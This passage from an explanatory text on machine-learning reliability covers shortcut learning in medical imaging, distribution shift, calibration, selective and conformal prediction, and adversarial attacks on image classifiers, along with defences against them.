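Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones, both far below the combined figure. AUC measures how often a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, across all such pairs. In the combined test, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH, so roughly 74% of pairs matched a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient. A rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the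 higher score gets all of these right. When both patients come from the same hospital, it is right half the time by chance, which adds about 12% of all pairs. Zech and colleagues computed an AUC of 0.861 for this rule.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

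To check that the first network exploited this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUC was 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai (a 9.9% rate, against 0.1% at the other hospital), the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

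Networks trained at just one of the two hospitals, however, did not perform significantly worse in Indiana, although there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, too few to detect a modest drop. Of the three networks, the one trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana. Pooling the data may have improved the network's performance in a new place, even though it made the test at the original hospitals greatly overstate that performance.

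Systems that detect COVID-19 from X-rays had a stronger version of the same problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built detectors the way several published systems had been built. They took 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH and 408 positive ones from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any consistent difference between the two sets therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The detectors scored high on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

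DeGrave and colleagues then mapped which pixels affected the output most. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times almost never had as large an effect. The networks had also learned some real signs of disease in the lungs, but these accounted for a minority of their performance.

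A test at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at a new hospital as well as at the old one. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to examine both what a model relies on and how it scores.

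### Hidden subgroups

A system can also fail in a new place because the mix of patients is different, even if its accuracy on each kind of patient stays the same. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. A network may learn to find the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Suppose that 80% of the positive test cases have a tube, and that the network detects 95% of the cases with a tube and 75% of those without. It would detect 91% of positive cases in the test, but only 75% in an emergency department where patients have not yet been treated, and these are the patients who most need the diagnosis.

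*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) names this problem and finds performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. It tries three ways to find these subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but this only finds the ones they think of. They can also look for patterns in a model's errors. Finally, software can group similar images without any labels, and people can then check whether the model does worse on one of the groups.

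### Equal scores, different models

Even models trained on identical data can behave differently in a new place. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures.

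D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but differ elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where the training data make a misleading cue useful. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a model that ignores the ink is less accurate on the test. With underspecification, a sound model may score just as well as an unsound one, and chance determines which one the developer gets.

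This fits the stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found. Their models scored from about 21% to 83% on the old test, and gaps that large carry over to new pictures, unlike gaps of a tenth of a point.

D'Amour and colleagues saw the same thing in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and two copies whose confidence matched on the familiar cameras differed on the new one. A company that retrains a model with the same data and settings should therefore test it again as if it were new.

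### Does more data solve the problem?

Many engineers respond to such failures by collecting more data. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of a traffic sign half hidden by a branch, which engineers usually address by adding more pictures of half-hidden signs. Cummings objects that this work never ends, because each new sensor or condition requires another round of collection.

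Larger networks and more training data have nevertheless helped a great deal. D'Amour and colleagues also tested larger networks that had first trained on about 300 million photographs. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 55.5% on heavily pixelated pictures, and from 25.9% to 52.0% on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. But copies of the larger network still differed from one another. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points on pictures with very low contrast, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

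*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition with 143 registered teams. In one task, teams had to detect objects using lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) mounted in positions not used in training. The organisers' baseline had a mean average precision of 0.605, and the winner reached 0.784. Cummings's objection was therefore too strong, because a team can prepare a detector for sensor positions it has no data from. The winner was still poor at judging speed, with an average error of 2.6 metres per second, compared with 0.6 for the runner-up.

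Another task moved detectors from cars to four-legged robots, which carry the sensor lower and shake it more. The winning team trained on six large driving collections and scored 58.5 out of 100. Its average precision for cars was 64.2 when boxes had to overlap the true ones by 50%, but only 25.4 when they had to overlap by 70%. The team gained 5.1 points simply by rotating every scan so that the ground was level, more than the 3.0 it gained from further training on the competition's own data.

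General-purpose models also competed, in a task that involved answering questions about traffic scenes, many shown in blurred or otherwise damaged pictures. The baseline scored 43.5 and the winner 61.0. The winner used a model with 8 billion weights and narrowly beat a team whose model had 72 billion. Newer models may do better. The leaderboards also omit the same systems' scores without the shift, so they measure how much good engineering can improve results under difficult conditions, but not how much the shift lowers accuracy.

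In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave four large pretrained robot-control models further training on simulated tasks, then tested them with three to five irrelevant objects on the table. One model, π0.5, fell from 94% to 61% success at stacking blocks. Another, SmolVLA, fell from 75% to 18% on a kitchen task. Broad pretraining did not protect the models, probably because the further training used a narrow set of scenes in which many irrelevant details coincided with success. Sun and colleagues reduced the drop in performance by penalizing models during training when their attention strayed from the relevant objects. With this penalty, π0.5 stacked the blocks in 88% of attempts despite the clutter.

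How much more training data helps depends on what has changed. Training on more varied images works well for unfamiliar inputs. But a model can't learn from other places' data that pneumonia is rare at a particular clinic, or that the clinic's radiologists use the word more strictly. Large datasets can also contain shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, and the pooled X-rays from two hospitals contained a shortcut that was absent from each hospital's data alone.

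### Predicting the loss in advance

It would help to know before deployment that a model will fail. Some methods estimate a model's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled examples collected there. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tried to predict failure without any examples from the new place. Monin trained small networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and added a coloured pixel to the corner of each picture to give away the answer. In many runs, accuracy with the pixel and accuracy without it rose together for a while, and then a lasting gap opened between them.

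A simple predictor used nine measurements from the last 100 steps of training, such as the loss and the network's average confidence, to predict whether a lasting gap would open within the next 200 steps. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 58% on a different network design, which was a distribution shift for the predictor itself. A version that used only measures of confidence transferred better.

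This is an early result on a toy problem with a single known shortcut. The predictor also estimates when a failure will happen, whereas a hospital would want to know how large it will be. For now, labelled cases from the new place are a much better guide.

### Remedies and their limits

A changed base rate is the easiest shift to correct. If sick patients look the same in both places, and the scores were accurate probabilities at the old base rate *b*, the odds at a new base rate *b′* are

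$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Adjusting a pneumonia detector's scores for how common the disease is in a new place requires no retraining. If 34% of patients had pneumonia where the detector was trained and 1% do in the new place, a score of 50% becomes about 2%. But the adjustment leaves the patients in the same order, so it cannot raise precision at a given recall.

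To prepare a system for changed inputs, developers use augmentation, training it on altered copies of the examples, such as blurred, darkened or shifted ones. Moving the stars and moons at random would have made position useless as a cue. But the developer has to think of the right alteration. Blurring the pictures, for example, would have left position just as informative.

Worst-group training deals with subgroups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while this method minimises the loss *L* of whichever group *g* is doing worst:

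$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights. Training a model to detect collapsed lungs would then have to improve its results on patients without a tube, even if there are few of them. But this requires a record of which patients have a tube. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the subgroups on which medical systems fail often don't match the information that developers have, such as age or sex. Some methods need fewer group labels. One trains a first model and then gives more weight to the examples on which that model did poorly, which can include mislabelled ones.

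Reweighting cannot help if the informative cases are missing, as in the COVID-19 data, where no healthy patient's X-ray came from the websites and no sick patient's came from the NIH. The remedy then is to collect better data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast alone revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on sick and healthy patients from the same Spanish region, their networks again did well on X-rays from that region and badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

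The most direct check is local revalidation, in which the new hospital tests the system on its own labelled cases before relying on it. This can reveal all three kinds of shift, but it requires labelling many X-rays when the disease is rare. In Indiana, 3,807 X-rays contained 39 cases of pneumonia. A recall of 97% on those cases has a 95% confidence interval from 87% to nearly 100%. At that base rate, a hospital would have to label about 10,000 X-rays to get 100 cases.

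The result may not hold for the whole hospital either. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). A network told the two departments' X-rays apart without error. A pneumonia detector that relies on the difference between them can pass a local test and then become less accurate when the hospital moves a machine from one department to the other.

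## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A hospital can estimate an X-ray detector's error rate by checking its results against labelled local cases, but the error rate does not show which patients the detector gets wrong. The hospital could act on the detector's confident results and send the rest to a radiologist. This works only if the detector tends to have low confidence when it is wrong, which ordinary training does not ensure.

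### Confidence and accuracy

Two classifiers can give the same answers with very different probabilities. The shop's classifier gave "I want my money back" raw outputs of 3.1, 0.9 and 0.2, which the softmax function turned into an 86% probability of a refund request. Doubling all its raw outputs would not change the class it chooses for any message, but would raise this probability to 98.5%. An accuracy test cannot show which probability is closer to the truth.

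Training tends to make a network's probabilities too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence in those answers. They saw the effect in a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

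A classifier is calibrated if, at every confidence level *p*, a share *p* of its answers are correct:

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

To measure how far a classifier is from this, testers group its answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group, or bin, with the share of correct answers. Suppose the shop's clerks check 1,000 classified messages:

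| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 3.0 |

The last column adds up to 7 points, which is the expected calibration error. For *n* answers in bins *B*<sub>m</sub>, the formula is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

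*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that measured calibration error depends on where the testers draw the bins and can be substantially biased. A useless model can also have zero calibration error. For example, if 10% of patients are ill, a model could give every patient a 10% risk and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell the sick from the healthy. Researchers therefore often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). This model's Brier score is 0.09, while a model that was certain and right about every patient would score 0.

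### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction works well. It divides every raw output by the same number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With *T* = 2, the refund message's probability falls from 86% to 64%. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples they did not use to train the network. The temperature does not change which class has the largest raw output, so accuracy stays the same.

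Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, raised the 110-layer network's calibration error to 25.5% because it overfitted the examples used to set those numbers.

Larger networks were worse calibrated in these 2017 experiments, but that pattern no longer reliably holds. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which calibration tended to improve with larger models and more training data, even on unfamiliar data.

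### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person or a backup. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. In the table above, the shop's classifier gets 23% of messages wrong if it answers all of them. If it answers only those above 70% confidence, coverage is 80% and the error rate is 17.5%. Above 90% confidence, coverage is 50% and the error rate is 10%, so the clerks handle half the messages and customers still receive some wrong answers.

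*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the best rule for declining to answer when doing so has a known cost. If a clerk's time costs $2 per message and a wrong answer costs $40, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below 5%. Applying this rule requires calibrated probabilities. A shop that wants to pass on the 20% of messages the system is most likely to get wrong only needs the system to rank messages correctly by their chance of error.

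A shop may also want to guarantee that at least 90% of the answers are right. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how many labelled cases this takes. Their method certifies a system if one with a 10% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of making as few errors on the same number of answered test cases. Answering 29 cases without an error is enough, because 0.9<sup>29</sup> is about 4.7%. But a system with a true error rate of 5% would usually make at least one error in 29 answers, so it needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of passing.

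If the shop wants a separate guarantee for each of 50 kinds of message, the requirement rises to 450 cases per kind. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, it rises to 13,407. A system that only just meets its target is therefore very hard to certify separately for each kind of message.

Priye and colleagues also measured how much work certified systems could do. A skin-lesion classifier that was right 86% of the time could answer every case under an 80% target but only 52% of cases under a 90% target. A comment filter could act on 97% of the comments it flagged as toxic under the 90% target. But about half the comments in its data were toxic, so more of its flags would be wrong on a forum where toxic comments are rare.

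Some systems pass doubtful cases to a second model. In picture-based crop insurance, farmers photograph their fields with a phone, and missed damage can cost them the payout. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes such a system, built using 23,804 photographs of Kenyan maize. A small model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If that probability exceeds a threshold, a second model determines whether the cause is drought or weeds.

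With a threshold of 0.5, the system found 97.4% of damaged crops and missed up to 54% fewer than a single model did. With a threshold of 0.6, the second model had less work, but the system missed 7.1% of damaged crops instead of 2.6%. When Hagbe and colleagues degraded the photographs, the first model sent more of them to the second model, which is the safer response. The second model stayed accurate, but it received clean copies of the photographs. In the field, both models would have to work from the same degraded photograph.

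### Conformal prediction

Another way to express doubt is to return several possible labels. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee on how often the right label is among them. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works on top of any trained model. With a 5% error target, the steps are:

1. Collect 999 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high value means that the model did badly on that case.
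3. Sort these values and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. For a new case, keep every label whose nonconformity score would be at most 0.92, which means every label with a probability of at least 8%.

For the refund message, the shop's classifier would return "refund request" (85.8%) and "delivery question" (9.5%) and drop "anything else" (4.7%). In general, with *n* calibration cases and an error target α, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. The set *C*(*X*) of labels for a new case *X* with the correct label *Y* then satisfies

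$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the proof, which assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. This is true when they are independent draws from one distribution. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The proof holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces longer lists of labels.

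Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the right label. The guarantee is for average coverage over many calibration samples and new cases. With a single calibration sample of 999 cases, the true coverage will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

Coverage can be much lower for some groups than the average. If it is 97% for nine tenths of patients and 77% for the rest, the average is still 95%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test in which standard conformal prediction reached its 90% target across a mix of ordinary and corrupted pictures. But it fell short on the kinds of pictures the model often got wrong, where a user most needs the warning.

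A developer can calibrate separately for each group known in advance, but each group then needs its own labelled cases. With fewer than 19, the 5% rule has to return every label. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee coverage for each individual case is to list all the labels every time. The 95% guarantee also does not mean that 95% of single-label sets are right, so a hospital that acts only on those sets has to measure their error rate separately.

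### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence can be highest for inputs that are least like the training data. Suppose a model separates two classes using one measurement *x*, the difference between its two raw outputs is 2*x*, and its training examples all lie between −2 and 2. Its confidence, measured as the softmax probability of the class it picks, is 88% at *x* = 1 and above 99.9999% at *x* = 10, far from any example. Training sets the border between the classes, and the softmax probability rises with distance from that border, whether or not there were any training examples nearby.

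Real networks are more complicated, but they can also stay confident when the input has become useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs with simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear pictures to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Some of the heavily clouded pictures were impossible for anyone to classify, but almost every model's confidence fell too little to match its drop in accuracy. Having the models decline the 10% of pictures they were least confident about improved accuracy on clear pictures but not under the heaviest cloud.

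Temperature scaling didn't help either, because Lehmann and colleagues had set the temperature using clear pictures, as a developer normally would. Under moderate cloud, the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average calibration error of 40.0% before scaling and 40.3% after. Another method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

The models pretrained on satellite or aerial images were the most overconfident, and their embeddings also changed least when image quality dropped. Their training may have favored features that stay stable when an image is degraded. The final layer would then receive nearly the same numbers as for a clear image, so its confidence would stay nearly as high. The link between stable embeddings and overconfidence is only a correlation, and one model, Panopticon, had stable embeddings but was the least overconfident.

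General-purpose models can have a similar weakness. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when the model received a third as many video frames.

Developers can instead check whether the input itself looks unfamiliar. Some methods measure how far its embedding is from those of the training examples. Others use a second network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images. This network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

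*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small robot race car. A network used the camera image to estimate the probability that the car would still be safely on the track a few moments later. The researchers then introduced darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. The network's confidence barely distinguished these runs from normal driving, with an average AUC of 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. The rebuilding error distinguished them better, with an AUC of 0.830. It also detected the steering faults, because a car that steers badly soon sees unfamiliar views of the track.

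Mao and colleagues used this error to set the temperature for each image. If ρ is the rebuilding error on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* is a weight they fitted on other kinds of disturbance, the main part of the formula is

$$T_{\text{image}} = T\,e^{w\rho}$$

A temperature of 3 turns a 95% estimate into 73%. Across the four faults, the average calibration error was 27.4% without correction, 21.8% with ordinary temperature scaling and 11.6% with the full method, which also averaged the estimates for each image and eight slightly altered copies of it. Averaging alone reduced the error to 16.2%.

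Even with better calibration, the safety network distinguished safe from unsafe moments less well in darkness, with an AUC of 0.676 compared with 0.944 in normal driving. Lowering its confidence cannot recover what the camera failed to capture, but a car can still slow down in response to the lower confidence.

### Guarantees under new conditions

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the calibration cases and the new cases come from different distributions. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease from patient data. With a 90% target, coverage was as high as 97% on data from the original source and as low as 22% on data from a new source. One model gave each patient at the new source a single label, and roughly three quarters of these labels were wrong. The study recommends monitoring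 coverage to detect distribution shift, but a hospital can calculate coverage only after it knows the true diagnoses.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study using COVID-19 data, found that good results on familiar data did not predict which models would fail. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, ranged from 84% to 99.9% in validation but from 12% to 100% in later tests. Continually adjusting the threshold as new answers came in restored average coverage but made the sets much less informative.

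Limits on the error rate of selective prediction held up better in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which tested text models under distribution shift. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered cases, with a 10% allowance for missing it, or about three of the 27 tests of the larger model. The study's own monitoring method missed the target in six tests while answering 60.1% of cases. Always applying the stricter of two thresholds reduced the misses to two, but the system then answered 52.7% of cases.

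Priye and colleagues examined what a developer can do when a system's certified precision no longer holds. They used classifiers that sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. About 6% of the original requests belonged to none of the classes, so any answer to them was wrong. The researchers certified the system for 90% precision and then raised the share of such requests to 30%. Precision on the requests it answered fell to 75.3%.

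If the developer knows the new share, they can repair this by reweighting, which means resampling the old labelled requests to match the new mix and setting the threshold again. This raised precision to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the new mix from unlabelled requests, the system answered 68.7% of requests but reached only 86.7% precision, below its target.

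Reweighting cannot help if the requests look the same but the right answers have changed. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the classifiers' confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, resetting the threshold with fresh labels gave 91.3% precision, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, no threshold passed the test and the system declined every request. This outcome is safe, but it depends on the developer noticing the change and collecting new labels. The researchers also tried a monitor that checked labels for 5% of the traffic. It detected a milder shift, of 2.5% severity, within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

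## Can someone make a system fail on purpose?

An attacker can make a model fail by altering its input, often only slightly. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Such a change can do more damage than a much larger accidental one, such as a new camera or a change in the weather, because the attacker can search for the change that causes the most errors.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in deep networks. Their software searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. It succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied. One ImageNet network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Each pixel typically changed by less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

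Random changes of that size have almost no effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen by the search, reduced accuracy to zero.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker may change each input *x*<sub>i</sub> by at most ε. The attacker raises the inputs that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative weights, so that every change pushes the score in the same direction:

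$$\sum_i w_i\bigl(x_i + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\bigr) = \sum_i w_i x_i + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If an attacker changes every input number by ε, choosing each direction so that all the changes push the score the same way, the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 input numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes every number by one brightness step, or 1/255, the score shifts by 5.9. In a model with two classes, that can turn a probability of 95% into 5%. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.015.

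Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Changes that large are visible, but people can still read the digits.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. But an attacker who has the network can calculate how much its loss would rise if one pixel became slightly brighter. This slope, the gradient, takes the place of the weight:

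$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The attack uses the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it works because engineers build networks to respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, which makes them easier to train. One such network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A system that sends only its low-confidence cases for review would have let most of these errors through.

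The linear explanation is probably incomplete. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an altered picture can lie many pieces away from the original. Steps in the direction of the attack crossed more pieces than steps in random directions. The network is therefore less linear in that direction than the explanation implies, but the attack still works.

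### Why one altered picture fools several models

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can train a substitute model and alter inputs to fool it, and those inputs may also fool the target. When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one small network, a second network misread 20.3% of them. The second network misread none when the digits were altered with slightly larger random noise instead. The first network misread 6.6% of the digits altered to fool the second.

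Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, to fool a second model, an altered input only has to move far enough in a direction that raises that model's loss, and that models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers further evidence that networks share features. Averaging the changes computed from several networks revealed recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

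Combining models therefore gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, and the combination still misclassified 87.9% of digits altered to fool only one of them.

### Stickers on a stop sign

A camera may miss a change of one brightness step, and a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues therefore used visible black and white stickers that resembled graffiti and were designed to work at many distances and angles.

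The researchers built two road-sign classifiers and had full access to both. In the laboratory, the first classifier mistook a stop sign with stickers on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 test positions, up to 40 feet away. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car. The attack worked in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, so a majority vote over the frames would not have corrected the mistake. Against the second classifier, similar stickers worked in 80% of laboratory positions and 87.5% of sampled frames.

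In these tests, the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With partly random cropping, the success rates averaged 70% and 60%. But a car's software must first find the sign in the whole scene, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that the object detectors of the time resisted the attack. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of the attack could fool a detector. The National Academies cite the experiment as evidence that altered signs could mislead autonomous vehicles, but it did not involve any vehicle's own system.

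*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out two other practical problems: an attacker has to alter every object separately, and people can see the alterations. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, but then the attacker needs access to the camera.

### Altered medical images

Medical images are easier to attack, because hospitals take them in standard positions and send them as files. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained classifiers for three diagnoses and altered the test images in ways people could not see. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

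| Test images | Diabetic eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Altered using the classifier itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered using a separately trained model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

The substitute models had the same design as their targets, which made transfer easier, but many medical systems do share a few standard designs. Average confidence on the transferred attacks was 91% to 93%, close to its level on unaltered images, so it was not useful for detecting them.

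Finlayson and colleagues described who might profit from such attacks, though they did not find anyone using them. Suppose an insurer pays for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a picture of another patient's melanoma, but the insurer could compare it with earlier pictures of the patient named in the claim. An altered picture of the right patient would pass that check. If the dermatologist altered only pictures of borderline cases, a human reviewer would have trouble proving that the diagnosis was wrong.

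As a defence, the imaging device can store a digital fingerprint of each picture as it takes it, so that the insurer can detect later changes. This requires no change to the classifier, but it would not stop someone who put a patterned patch on the lens.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to make the model itself more resistant. For each batch of training examples, the software finds small changes δ that raise the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered examples:

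$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

The condition under "max" is that no input number may change by more than ε. The software repeats the search as the weights change, because old attacks may no longer be the worst ones. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Current methods typically search in ten steps, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

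RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended models under a standard set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a model gets right under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right without one. In the table, the figures for the ordinary network and the 2018 model come from an early version of the leaderboard. The other figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models with ordinary ones.

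| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, most robust model (up to 4 steps) | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), an add-on applied to a network after adversarial training. On unaltered pictures, the best ordinary models reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes about thirteen times as many errors on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 points instead of 12.0.

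Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 pictures would level off at about 90%, even with larger models and more data. They estimate that people would also score about 90%, because some altered pictures no longer match their original labels. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips.

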